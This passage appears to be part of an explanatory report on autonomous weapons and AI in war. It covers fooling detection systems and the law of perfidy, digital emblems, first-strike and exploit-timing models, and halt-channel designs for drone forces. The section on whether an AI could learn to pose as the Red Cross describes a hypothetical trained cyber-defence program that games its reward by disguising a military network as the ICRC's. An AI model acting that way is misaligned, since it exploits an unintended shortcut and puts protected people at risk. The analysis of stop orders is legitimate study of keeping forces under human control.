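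Simple disguises can work too. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has described a test of a detection system trained to recognise people walking. US Marines got past it by somersaulting, hiding under a cardboard box and dressing as a tree.

None of these tests involved a weapon programmed to spare anything marked with a red cross. Researchers who design such stickers can often test them on the target program or a similar one, and newer software may resist patterns that fooled older versions. But an enemy might be able to pass a truck off as an ambulance just by painting a red cross on it, without any special pattern.

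### Is a deceived sensor a deceived adversary?

Article 37 refers to inviting "the confidence of an adversary" and leading "him to believe" that the law protects someone. The lawyer Jonathan Kwik and the defence technologist Adriaan Wiese report in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that some commentators think this wording covers only the deception of humans. On this reading, fooling a program into labelling an image "ambulance" resembles camouflage, because the program has no beliefs and no confidence to betray.

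The opposing argument is that the adversary is the armed force that built or sent the weapon. Its commanders trusted the enemy not to abuse the emblem, so they programmed the weapon to spare anyone displaying it. The trick works only because they chose to obey the law. If the law allowed such tricks, armies would have a reason to remove that programming, and real patients and prisoners would suffer.

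This second reading fits the rule's purpose better. It also sensibly distinguishes a pattern that makes a truck look like an ambulance, which exploits a legal protection, from one that makes it look like a rock. But a criminal court may hesitate to read the words "him to believe" so broadly, and a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody was killed, injured or captured.

| Trick | Perfidy that Article 37 forbids? | Misuse under Article 38? |
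|---|---|---|
| Troops cover a truck with a net so that a drone misses it | No, this is a ruse | No |
| Troops paint a red cross on an ammunition truck and a drone spares it | Not if nobody is killed, injured or captured as a result | Yes |
| Soldiers raise empty hands to a robot, then blow it up | Probably not if no person is hurt | No |
| Soldiers raise empty hands to a robot, then shoot the troops who come to collect them | Yes | No |
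| A pattern looks like random blotches to people but like an ambulance to a drone, and troops in the truck then kill enemy soldiers | Disputed | Probably not, because there is no visible emblem |

### Could an AI learn to pose as the Red Cross?

Kwik and Wiese ask whether an AI might discover this kind of deception on its own. Their example is a program that defends a military computer network, learns by trial and error, and is rewarded for reducing successful attacks. It might find from its data that attackers tend to avoid systems belonging to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Such programs can already create decoys that make one network look like another. Disguising the military network as the ICRC's would then earn a higher reward, at least against an enemy who respects the law.

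They think this is feasible but report no experiment or real case. Each step is plausible, since programs trained this way often find shortcuts their designers didn't intend. Whether a particular program would find this one depends on what information it can read and which disguises it can create.

The lack of human intent might not excuse the army. Kwik and Wiese argue that the ban on misusing the red cross is absolute, so it makes no difference whether the operators foresaw the trick or whether it fooled a person or another AI. The wording of Article 38 supports them on the red cross, but less clearly on the white flag, since it bans only deliberate misuse of that flag.

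Kwik and Wiese recommend further training in which people mark certain names and signs as forbidden, though they admit this is technically difficult. A simpler safeguard would be a separate filter that blocks any decoy imitating an organisation on a protected list. It would miss organisations that aren't on the list, but the program couldn't learn to evade the filter as long as it had no access to it.

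### How a digital emblem would work

The ICRC wants a version of its emblem that software can verify. Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Emblems*, set out what such a system would have to do. For a hospital's computer, the process might go like this:

1. An authority, such as a government, permits the hospital to use the emblem and records the permission.
2. The hospital creates a digital emblem that names the protected computer by its internet domain name, and adds a digital signature.
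3. Before attacking the computer, a military program looks up the emblem, for example in the internet's directory of domain names.
4. The program checks that the signature is valid, that the emblem belongs to this computer and that a recognised authority gave permission.
5. If everything is in order, the program leaves the computer alone.

Because the emblem names the computer, copying it to a military server with a different name wouldn't work.

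The lookup in step 3 must not reveal who is asking. Otherwise, the owner of a network could use emblems to get warning of an attack by watching for lookups from enemy addresses, and armies would avoid checking. Fainchtein and colleagues suggest hiding each lookup among many others. Ordinary directory lookups are already partly hidden this way, because they often pass through shared servers that answer from stored copies.

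This secrecy makes it harder to investigate an attack. The hospital could prove that its emblem was available at the time, but not that the attacker had read it. An attacker that kept a record of the check would have little reason to publish it.

If a thief steals the hospital's signing key, he can create false emblems that pass every check. The draft therefore requires some protection against stolen keys, such as a way to cancel them or permissions that expire quickly. If each permission lasted seven days and the authority refused to renew it, the thief could use the key for a week at most. But a hospital that lost its internet connection for more than a week, possibly because of the same fighting that made it need an emblem, would lose its valid emblem too. Cancelling the key is faster, but an offline program won't receive the cancellation.

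A valid emblem also can't show what the computer is doing. If the hospital let an army run its communications on a protected server, the signature would still be correct. Someone would have to discover the misuse and persuade the authority to withdraw permission.

The system would do little to help an autonomous drone recognise protected people or vehicles on a road. Under the working group's current rules, an emblem must identify its object by a domain name, which an ambulance or a surrendering soldier doesn't have. The draft mentions chips attached to physical objects as a possible extension, but the type it names can be read only from a few centimetres away. A longer-range transmitter could reach the drone, but it would also reveal the ambulance's position to an enemy who doesn't respect the emblem.

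### The state of the standard in 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, is developing the digital emblem. Ermert reports in *DIEM* that at a meeting in Dublin the IETF postponed the start of work because members disagreed about who should benefit. Members who wanted wider coverage seem to have prevailed, since the requirements draft covers diplomatic pouches, hazardous waste, the press and wetlands as well as hospitals.

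The working group planned to call for final comments on its requirements by 30 November 2025, according to IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)*, but it published another draft on 6 July 2026. ADEM, the ICRC's proposed design, had a detailed specification by January 2026, but in July the IETF still listed it as a related document, not one the group had adopted. Kwik and Wiese report that ADEM has been tested at an exercise of NATO's cyber defence centre, but don't give the results. Even a finished standard would protect hospitals only from armies that chose to build the check into their software.

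## Does the power to disable an enemy's forces encourage striking first?

The power to disable an enemy's forces can encourage a country to strike first if its leaders expect the attack to work and don't expect nuclear retaliation. A government that could halt most of a rival's forces at once would have a reason to act before the rival did the same, and a rival that knew this might act even sooner. But an attacker can rarely be sure that a secret, untested attack will work, and no country has publicly shown that it can disable another's forces this way. More capable AI could make such attacks more or less likely to succeed, depending largely on how fast armies repair the flaws it finds.

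### The burglar downstairs

The economist Thomas Schelling studied this problem for RAND in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

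Schelling found that this fear does not feed on itself when both players are calm and know the odds. Suppose each side has some known chance of attacking for no good reason, such as madness or a technical mistake. In his example, where a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, a 20 per cent chance on each side leaves both better off waiting, while an 80 per cent chance makes both attack. Fear of the other side's fear doesn't change the result, because both sides can make the same calculation.

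A spiral begins when fear makes each side more likely to attack by mistake. Schelling's example is a warning system that sometimes mistakes seagulls for aircraft. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence that an attack has begun, so it is more likely to respond to seagulls by attacking its rival. The rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence. A government that worries about a disabling attack could likewise mistake an ordinary fault that cuts contact with its drones for the start of such an attack.

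### When does striking beat waiting?

Suppose two countries each have a secret way to halt the other's forces that will work only once. Each values peace at 100, disabling the other at 80, an ordinary war at 20 and being disabled at 0. These invented values make peace the best outcome for both. A first strike disables the enemy with probability d and otherwise leads to an ordinary war. One country suspects that, if it waits, the other will strike with probability r.

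Striking is worth 80d + 20(1 − d), or 20 + 60d. Waiting is worth 100 if the enemy holds back and 20(1 − d) if it strikes, which averages 100 − (80 + 20d)r. Striking is therefore better when

r > (80 − 60d) ÷ (80 + 20d).

If a first strike works 30 per cent of the time, leaders should attack first only if they think the enemy is more than 72 per cent likely to strike. If it works 90 per cent of the time, that threshold falls to 27 per cent.

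A fear spiral could quite easily raise the chance of a strike to the lower figure. Suppose each country's chance of striking is 10 per cent plus 0.7 times the other country's chance. If both start at 10 per cent, their chances rise to 17, 22, 25 and then 28 per cent, which is enough to make a calm government attack with the better weapon. With the worse weapon, the chances would level off at 33 per cent, far below the 72 per cent needed to make it attack.

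The results also depend heavily on two assumptions. In the basic model, a country that decides to strike always strikes first. Striking gains less if two strikes might land together and cause an ordinary war. The model also leaves out nuclear retaliation. The last column of the table keeps the basic model but adds a 5 per cent chance that a first strike brings a nuclear reply, valued at −1,000.

| Chance that a first strike works | Suspicion needed in the basic model | If two strikes would land together | With a 5% chance of a nuclear reply |
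|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 91% | Never worth striking |
| 60% | 48% | 79% | Never worth striking |
| 90% | 27% | 59% | 81% |

Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation offsets most of the gain from striking first. That chance also makes the enemy less likely to strike, which reduces suspicion on both sides.

The model also assumes that the countries can't negotiate, that a disabled force never recovers, and that both sides know the true value of d. Real leaders would have to estimate d, and they could be badly wrong.

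### Why a country can't display an exploit

A country can show its missiles to an enemy without making them much less dangerous. The Soviet Union paraded missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph its bases. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue that this openness helped keep the peace, because each side could see that a nuclear war would be a disaster.

An exploit, which is a way of using a flaw in a computer system, is much better for winning a war than for deterring one. If a government describes an exploit in enough detail to be believed, the enemy can usually repair the flaw with a software update. If the government stays vague, the enemy may think it is bluffing. Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions, such as a device hidden in hardware that the victim can't remove quickly. A government could reveal such a device and still threaten to use it,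 at least for a while.

Secrecy also creates a danger that Schelling's burglar doesn't capture. A country that hasn't noticed the exploit has no reason to fear it, so it may take risks in a crisis because it wrongly believes its weapons still work. The attacker won't back down either, because it knows they don't. Gartzke and Lindsay set out what might happen in a nuclear crisis:

| Has someone compromised the command system? | What its owner knows | Likely result |
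|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing unusual | Deterrence holds |
| Yes | Nothing unusual | Higher risk of war through false confidence |
| Yes | It has found the intrusion but can't remove it | It backs down, or fires while it still can |
| No | It has a false alarm that it can't resolve | It falls for a bluff, or fires while it thinks it still can |
| Yes or no | It believes it has fixed the problem | The balance returns, but distrust grows |

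They consider a crisis between a strong and a weak nuclear power, such as the United States and North Korea, the most dangerous, because the stronger country is more able to break into its rival's command systems and the weaker one is less able to notice. This is a theory rather than a finding from past crises, since governments keep their exploits and their nuclear command systems secret.

There is some evidence that governments have considered such attacks. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a NATO source, about an American programme called CANOPY WING. The plans reportedly included using computer-simulated voices to send false commands to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay think that such a deception would have made sense only together with an attack on the Soviet nuclear forces, because the Soviets would eventually have restored their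 communications. More generally, a temporary halt is useful mainly to a side that is ready to attack before it ends.

### When to use an exploit that may expire

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, offer a way to calculate when an exploit is worth using. They call the chance that it will still work next year if its owner uses it now its *stealth*, S. The chance that it will still work if the owner saves it is its *persistence*, P. The owner also has to choose a threshold, using the exploit only when the stakes are at least that high. The exploit is then worth

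V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

where p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today.

Suppose a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6. An exploit that halts a drone fleet would probably work only once, so S is 0. If P is 0.95 and w is 0.9, an exploit used on a roll of 4 or more is worth 2.5 ÷ (0.145 + 0.4275), or 4.37. It is worth 4.26 if used only on a 5 or 6, and 4.20 if used on a 3 or more, so the best threshold is 4.

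The stakes of international crises are less even than the numbers on a die, because a few crises matter far more than the rest. The last column therefore repeats the calculation with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32.

| Chance that an unused exploit survives the year | Rolls worth using it on, with even stakes | Rolls worth using it on, with uneven stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 to 6 | 5 and 6 |
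| 50% | 2 to 6 | 4 to 6 |
| 10% | Any | Any |

A country with a durable exploit should save it for a major crisis. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn against judging how vulnerable a system is by what happens to it in quiet years. If an exploit is likely to expire soon, its owner should use it over smaller matters. That may leave fewer exploits in reserve for a major war, but it causes more attacks in the meantime. The most dangerous moment may be during a serious crisis, when the owner learns that the enemy is about to update its software.

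The formula covers only one side's choice. It doesn't include the enemy's fear or exploits, which Axelrod and Iliev left for later research. But it does explain why the owner of an exploit may feel pressure to act even when it doesn't expect an attack.

### Why an attacker may hold back

An army can test a missile on a range, but it can't rehearse a secret attack on the enemy's real network without risking discovery. It can practise on a copy, but the copy may differ in some small way that matters. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks most nuclear powers have some ability to penetrate a rival's nuclear command system, but stresses that remote access is hard to gain.

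Even a sophisticated attack can leave most of its target working. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, used four previously unknown software flaws and escaped detection for 17 months. Yet Axelrod and Iliev report that it disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges, and that Iran seems to have repaired the damage within two months. Its designers chose subtle damage to keep the worm hidden, so a blunter weapon might have done more. But a first strike that stopped only a fifth of an enemy's missiles would be catastrophic for the attacker.

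Variety within a force also protects it. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, points out that an attacker needs a separate exploit and separate access for each kind of system. Suppose an exploit has a 60 per cent chance of halting a force that runs one program. If the force instead runs three unrelated programs and the attacker has an equally good exploit for each, the chance of halting everything falls to 22 per cent (0.6³). In the model above, that raises the suspicion needed for a first strike from 48 to 80 per cent.

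Past cyber operations are also somewhat reassuring. Schneider reviews studies of real incidents, wargames and surveys, which found that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes calm them. Even the effect of the KA-SAT attack on Ukraine's army is disputed. But most of this evidence concerns spying, sabotage and harassment, so it is a weaker guide to how a government would react if it thought it was about to lose control of its whole force.

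Leaders may also not feel the doubts that should restrain them. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer conclude from wargames that the greater danger is overconfidence in exploits, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. Uncertainty can restrain leaders only if someone tells them how uncertain their advisers are.

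The same study found that vulnerability encouraged governments to automate their forces or to give subordinates advance authority to act. Both measures make it harder to paralyse a force by attacking its leaders. They also make it harder for those leaders to call off a mistaken attack, so precautions against a false stop order can cause a genuine one to fail.

### What automation and better AI change

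Automation tends to raise the possible gain from a first strike, because a highly automated force that shares one program may stop altogether. A human army that loses its network can usually keep fighting, though less well.

AI systems that search for software flaws could raise or lower an enemy's chance of success. Suppose the program that runs a fleet of drones contains 20 flaws, each of which would let an enemy halt the fleet. The enemy succeeds if it finds at least one that the owner hasn't fixed. The table assumes that the two sides' searches are independent, and its last column uses the basic model.

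| Situation | Enemy finds each flaw | Owner fixes each flaw in time | Chance that the enemy can halt the fleet | Suspicion needed to strike first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts search | 30% | 80% | 71% | 40% |
| AI searches, and fixes reach the drones quickly | 60% | 95% | 46% | 59% |
| AI searches, but fixes arrive no faster than before | 60% | 80% | 92% | 25% |

The same AI tools therefore make a first strike less attractive in the second row and more attractive in the third. Repair could realistically be slow, because a drone may be in storage or at the front when a patch appears, and an army has to test the patch before trusting it. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30 per cent of published flaws in common software still had no patch after a month, though those figures are old and concern ordinary computers.

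Faster searching for flaws also shortens the time an exploit remains usable. Axelrod and Iliev cite research on two web browsers in which other people independently found only 3 to 5 per cent of the known flaws within three years, so a secret exploit could once last a long time. They predicted that more searching would shorten that time and lead owners to use their exploits sooner. AI could have that effect even if it helped defenders more than attackers. The danger would be greatest while weapons still contained old flaws that both sides expected to disappear soon.

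### Could AI make a nuclear first strike succeed?

A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani call this capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to a summary by the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, they think AI may help an attacker find targets, but that physics and countermeasures impose severe limits. They also argue that nobody can test a first strike or a malware campaign on the real target, so it is nearly impossible to be confident that either would work.

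The opposing argument depends more on cheap hardware than on secret code. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold. A country that led in AI could then quickly build what it needed to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, while the rival would struggle to build countermeasures.

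Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument about software. Even if an AI system finds a thousand flaws, a president can't know exactly what will happen when they are all exploited at once for the first time. Their point about testing is weaker for hardware, since a country can test an interceptor or a sensor on its own ranges. But the cheap-hardware argument depends on a forecast of costs about a decade ahead, and on the rival failing to respond to a huge building programme that it could probably see.

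A visible programme might also cause a war before it was finished, because the rival could decide to attack while its own weapons still worked. Edward Geist of RAND warned of something similar in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2018), saying that AI might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate". North Korea's 2022 nuclear law contains a comparable idea. Schneider notes that it threatens a pre-emptive nuclear war if leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming.

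*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that worry about AI's risks might also make governments more cautious about where they use it, and describes the evidence so far as nascent at best.

### Could countries agree to spare command systems?

Governments could promise not to attack the systems that command each other's forces, especially those that command nuclear forces. An attacker has its own reason to keep such a promise, because destroying the enemy's command system may leave the enemy's leaders unable to order a surrender or ceasefire, and units with authority to act alone may fight on.

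In *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2017) argues for binding rules on cyberwar. She reports that many governments prefer none, because they think compliance would be hard to verify and technology changes too fast. How serious the verification problem is depends on what the rules forbid.

A ban on possessing exploits would be nearly impossible to verify. Satellites can count missile silos, but an exploit may be a small file that anyone can copy, and no intelligence agency would let a rival search its computers. If a ban covered only the use of exploits, the victim might not discover a violation until its forces stopped responding. As Schelling observed about agreements to prevent surprise attack, compensation is no remedy if breaking the agreement starts an all-out war.

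A ban on entering certain networks is more practical, because the owner can look for intruders. If the owner had a 30 per cent chance each year of finding an intruder, it would have an 83 per cent chance of finding one who stayed for five years. It would still have to work out who the intruder was, and it might not be able to tell a spy from a saboteur, since both break in by similar methods. The ban would therefore have to cover spying too, which governments would be reluctant to accept because they want to know what a rival's nuclear forces are doing.

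Schelling proposed relying instead on things the other side can see. He compared the two enemies to distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until he has one. In the reprinted essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (2005), he argued that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack can be part of a sound military policy.

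A government could tell a rival about a flaw in the rival's nuclear command system. The rival could check the flaw and write its own patch, and the government would have given up one way of striking first. This would reassure the rival only a little, because it couldn't know how many other exploits the government had kept. But the patch would also reduce the danger from third parties who might have found the same flaw.

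Countries can also separate their nuclear and conventional command networks, so that an enemy trying to halt a drone force doesn't disable nuclear communications by accident. Schneider warns that if the separate nuclear network depends on a few large hubs, an attacker knows exactly what it would be disabling and may be more tempted to strike. She considers a separate network with many small nodes and several paths between them the most resilient, but also the least efficient and most expensive.

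## Can a force be easy for its commanders to stop and hard for its enemy?

A force can be both easier for its commanders to stop and harder for an enemy to disable if it receives stop orders over several channels that don't fail together. Engineering and money can therefore resolve much of the conflict between the two aims. But channels usually share some weakness, and adding more doesn't protect a force from an officer who misuses real authority. Each defence also leaves a gap, so designers have to compare whole designs rather than individual defences.

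### Voting over three channels

Suppose a drone listens for stop orders on three independent channels. Each channel delivers a genuine order 90 per cent of the time, and an enemy who tries to forge an order there has a 1 per cent chance of success.

If the drone obeys an order on any one channel, 99.9 per cent of genuine orders get through (1 − 0.1³), and an enemy who tries all three channels succeeds about 3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³). If the drone needs the order on two channels, 97.2 per cent of genuine orders get through (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1), and the enemy's chance falls to 0.03 per cent. If it needs all three, only 72.9 per cent get through, and the enemy's chance is one in a million.

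The two-out-of-three rule delivers 97.2 per cent of genuine orders, compared with 90 per cent for a single channel, and lets through 0.03 per cent of forgeries, compared with 1 per cent. Industrial plants use the same rule to decide when sensors should trigger an emergency shutdown, and the trade magazine PTQ (2024) recommends it to address both kinds of error.

Safety engineers call a false stop a "spurious trip". *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes two safety valves on one pipe, either of which can stop the flow in an emergency or by mistake. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it. Soldiers could likewise bypass a halt receiver after repeated false stops, and a real stop order might then fail to ground their drones.

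### What a shared weakness does to the figures

Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They concluded that, depending on the equipment, engineers should expect 11 to 20 per cent of dangerous failures to share a cause, compared with the 5 to 7 per cent suggested in an industry handbook.

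Suppose 15 per cent of each channel's failures affect all three channels at once, and 15 per cent of successful forgeries work on all three. Each channel alone is as reliable and as hard to forge as before.

| Channels needed | Genuine orders delivered, no shared weakness | Forgeries that work, no shared weakness | Genuine orders delivered, 15% shared | Forgeries that work, 15% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
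| Any one | 99.9% | 3.0% | 98.4% | 2.7% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | 96.4% | 0.17% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 75.1% | 0.15% |

The strictest rule loses most of its advantage. A forgery is now 1,500 times as likely to succeed, because one trick can work on all three channels. The rule also delivers slightly more genuine orders, because the channels' failures now tend to coincide. The safety-engineering company exida describes the same effect in industrial shutdown systems and calls it counterintuitive. If the channels shared every weakness, all three rules would perform like a single channel.

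The oil and gas data cover accidental failures of valves and detectors, so 15 per cent is only a rough guide for radio channels. The figure could be much higher in war, because an enemy looks for weaknesses that the channels share.

A failure at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming shows how one small faulty part can defeat extensive redundancy. Five underground control centres there share control of 50 Minuteman missiles, so if one fails, the others can take over. On 23 October 2010, all five lost contact with all 50 missiles for a little under an hour. Borja (2020), in *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing*, reports that one analysis traced the fault to a single loose circuit card, which had jammed the line the centres took turns using. A similar fault had occurred in 1998, but the Air Force had not carried out all the recommended repairs. It spent more than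 $10 million on improvements in 2011.

### Twenty keys for a thousand drones

Dividing a force among several keys limits the damage if an enemy steals one. If 1,000 drones are split evenly among 20 keys, an enemy who steals one key can stop only 50 drones, or 5 per cent of the force.

The disadvantage appears when the commander wants to stop all 1,000 drones. If the order for each key gets through 99 per cent of the time, all 20 get through only 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). Some drones would therefore carry on about once in every five or six attempts, though usually only the 50 that share one key. With a single key, the order would fail only once in a hundred attempts, but all 1,000 drones would then carry on.

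Repeating the order helps a lot if the failures are random. In that case, a second attempt to reach each group raises the chance of a complete halt to 99.8 per cent. Repetition helps much less if an enemy jams the same group each time.

Designers also have to decide which drones share a key. If the 50 drones on one key are all in the same place, a thief who steals that key can open a gap in the front. Spreading them along the whole front means the thief can weaken each sector by only 5 per cent, but a commander who wants to stop one sector then has to use all 20 keys.

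More keys also mean more work. Crews must visit Minuteman missile launch sites every year to change the launch codes, a job that can take up to 20 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

### Other ways to limit a false stop

| Measure | What it protects against | What it leaves open | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several officers must approve | One traitor or one stolen login | A false report that deceives all of them | Anyone who can block the order by refusing |
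| The pause expires | A single forged or replayed order | Jamming that prevents the commander from renewing a real pause | Units in the field, which resume by themselves |
| The halt is reversible | Permanent loss of the weapon | A forged or jammed order to resume | Whoever can order the force to resume |
| The halt happens in stages | A forgery that works on only one channel | An enemy who needs only a short pause | Junior officers who can order the first stage |
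| The receiver has a wartime setting | Forged stop orders in battle | A forged or premature change of setting | Whoever can change the setting |

### Requiring several approvals

American missile crews work under a voting system that guards against both launching without an order and failing to launch when ordered. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, launching a Minuteman takes votes from two separate crews, and the two members of each crew must turn their keys and switches together. If one control centre tries to block an authorised launch, others can override it. The Air Force also screens crews for people who might launch without an order or refuse a real one. The loose circuit card at Warren is good evidence that the weapon system once had a single point of failure, though an officer told Wiese that it has none.

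A stop order could need more approvals as it reaches more units. One officer might be able to stop the 50 drones that share a single key, while stopping all 1,000 would take two officers. A traitor acting alone could then halt only 5 per cent of the force. But approvals take time. If three officers check an order one after another and each needs two minutes, a drone flying at 120 kilometres per hour covers 12 kilometres before it receives the order.

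Frankel adds that if a government passes launch authority down to lower-level commanders, it should also pass down the authority to destroy the missiles. Otherwise a local commander could start an attack that only a distant headquarters could stop, perhaps over a broken link. The rule makes sense, but it also gives more people the ability to stop an attack wrongly.

### Pauses that expire

The Minuteman force also uses a hold that lasts only as long as someone keeps renewing it. An aircraft can launch the missiles by radio if the ground centres are out of action, but working ground centres continuously block such commands. During the 2010 failure, the centres couldn't send the blocking signal. Borja points out that they could not have prevented a launch if someone had copied the aircraft's command, though copying it would have been very difficult.

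Suppose a pause order stops a drone force for 15 minutes, and the commander renews it every five minutes for as long as the pause is needed. One forged order stops the force for at most 15 minutes. But an enemy who jams the renewals can end a genuine pause in 10 to 15 minutes. That may be acceptable in a battle, where commanders mostly use pauses to check something. During a ceasefire it would be dangerous, because anyone with a jammer could restart the fighting. Commanders therefore need a separate ceasefire order that lasts until they cancel it, and designers could require that order to arrive on two channels.

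### Reversible and permanent halts

A hold that someone has to remove by hand gives the best protection against a forged order to resume. Maintenance crews already use extra pins and switches to keep a missile from launching while they work on it. Borja notes that the Air Force could keep these in place every day, but a crew would have to visit each silo before a launch, which would take minutes to hours. Such a hold would suit drones in storage or a long ceasefire better than a force that must react to a surprise attack.

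A drone can circle while its commander checks an order, and a ground robot can wait, but a ballistic missile can't pause in flight and can only be halted permanently. The two aims therefore conflict more sharply for nuclear missiles than for most other weapons. Cruise missiles are an intermediate case, because they fly for hours and can steer. Frankel suggested that an abort order could disarm one, send it towards an ocean or the North Pole, and make it climb to where others could see it more easily, though the owner would still lose the missile.

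### Staged halts

A staged halt can use a different voting rule for each stage. A drone could hold fire for two minutes after an order on one channel, fly home after an order on two, and shut down permanently only after an order on all three. If the channels are independent, 99.9 per cent of genuine orders would produce at least a hold, and 97.2 per cent would send the drone home. A forger would have a 3 per cent chance of causing a hold but only a one in a million chance of causing a permanent shutdown.

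The weak point is repetition, because an enemy who has broken into one channel could send a new hold every two minutes. Designers could let the drone accept only three holds in a row on one channel, which would limit the enemy to six minutes. But if the enemy is jamming the other two channels, a genuine commander could not hold the drone for longer than six minutes either. Any other limit would also restrict the enemy and the commander equally.

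A commander could also halt the force group by group. If 20 groups stopped 30 seconds apart, a complete halt would take nine and a half minutes. Officers would have time to notice a false order while most of the force was still working, but after a genuine order, some drones would keep attacking for more than nine minutes.

### A receiver with a wartime setting

Nuclear states already change how tightly they control their weapons as they move from peace to war. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, argues that every nuclear state eventually gives its units the physical ability to fire, and that they differ mainly in when. He thinks Pakistan keeps tight control in peacetime but would loosen it early in a crisis because it fears India might cut its communications. China seems willing to wait until much later because it trusts its command system to survive. Narang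 had to infer much of this, since governments keep these arrangements secret.

A halt receiver could follow the same pattern, accepting stop orders easily in peacetime and requiring more proof in war. But mistakes are also likely in a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses an established red line. Switching off the means of stopping those weapons at the same time would add to that risk. Frankel therefore wanted to keep the abort receivers on throughout a crisis, and to send his disable code only after an irreversible decision to attack.

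A drone's receiver can have settings between fully on and fully off. In wartime, it could require a stop order to arrive on two channels instead of one, which would reduce the chance of obeying a forgery from 3 to 0.03 per cent and still let through 97.2 per cent of genuine orders. If technicians choose the setting by cable before take-off, neither the enemy nor the commander can change it by radio.

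### Three complete designs

These measures affect one another, so it helps to compare three designs for the same 1,000 drones. The first is easy to stop because it obeys an order from any one officer over any one channel. It has one key for the whole force and shuts down permanently. The second is hard for an enemy to disable because a stop order needs three officers and all three channels. It has 20 keys and pauses for only 15 minutes at a time. The third uses the staged halt, with 20 keys, and requires a second officer for any hold longer than two minutes. The percentages assume independent channels.

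| What happens | Easy to stop | Hard to disable | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genuine order goes out | 99.9% of drones shut down | 72.9% pause | 99.9% hold; 97.2% go home |
| The enemy tries to forge an order on every channel | 3% chance of a permanent shutdown | One in a million chance of a pause | 3% chance of a short hold; 0.03% chance of a return home |
| A thief steals one key | All 1,000 drones are at risk | 50 are at risk | 50 are at risk |
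| The enemy jams two channels | The drones still stop | The drones carry on | The drones hold for up to six minutes |
| One officer is disloyal | He can shut down the force | He can block every stop order | He can cause short holds or block a return home |
| All the drones share a software flaw | All are at risk | All are at risk | All are at risk |

The staged design is probably the best of the three for most drone forces. It isn't the best in every row, but none of its results is as bad as permanently losing the whole force to one officer or failing to stop when an enemy jams two channels. It would be a poor choice for drones defending a position that could be lost in a two-minute gap.

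The voting and the keys can't fix the problem in the last row. A second program on half the drones would help, though it would cost more. Designers should also test the halt circuit for both errors. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a similar check of the systems that destroy stray rockets. Engineers must look for hidden electrical paths in any part that could block the system or set it off by accident.

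### The case for putting stopping first

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019), governments want to prevent accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, but they also want to be able to launch them whenever they decide to, even after a surprise attack. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma.

One argument for giving priority to stopping is that an attack is often irreversible, while a halted unit can usually start again. Forces also spend most of their time at peace, when an accident or a misunderstanding is a greater danger than a forged stop order. The RAND analyst Paul Davis (2019) similarly argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that American nuclear modernisation should put more emphasis on assured control and on avoiding accidents and unwise use.

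The argument also applies to ordinary weapons. If a commander discovers that a target is a hospital, the law requires the commander to stop the attack, however well the weapon resists interference. A government that can't stop its own forces can't keep a ceasefire it has signed, and elected leaders lose control of a war when they most need it.

### The case for putting resilience first

People who prioritize resilience answer that averages are misleading, because an enemy chooses when to attack. It will send a false stop order during an invasion, when a few minutes could decide the outcome. A halt can also kill civilians, for example if an enemy switches off the missiles that defend their city.

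Deterrence strengthens the argument. Narang notes that an enemy who had mapped a state's nuclear command system might be able to neutralise that state's entire force, and that some states can't risk letting their force "fail impotent". A rival may also attack because it wrongly thinks it has found a way to shut the force down. Weaker states have the most reason to worry, since they often have poor communications and can't replace what they lose.

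### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how to weigh foreign civilians against one's own soldiers. But much of it depends on facts, and the voting figures show which facts matter.

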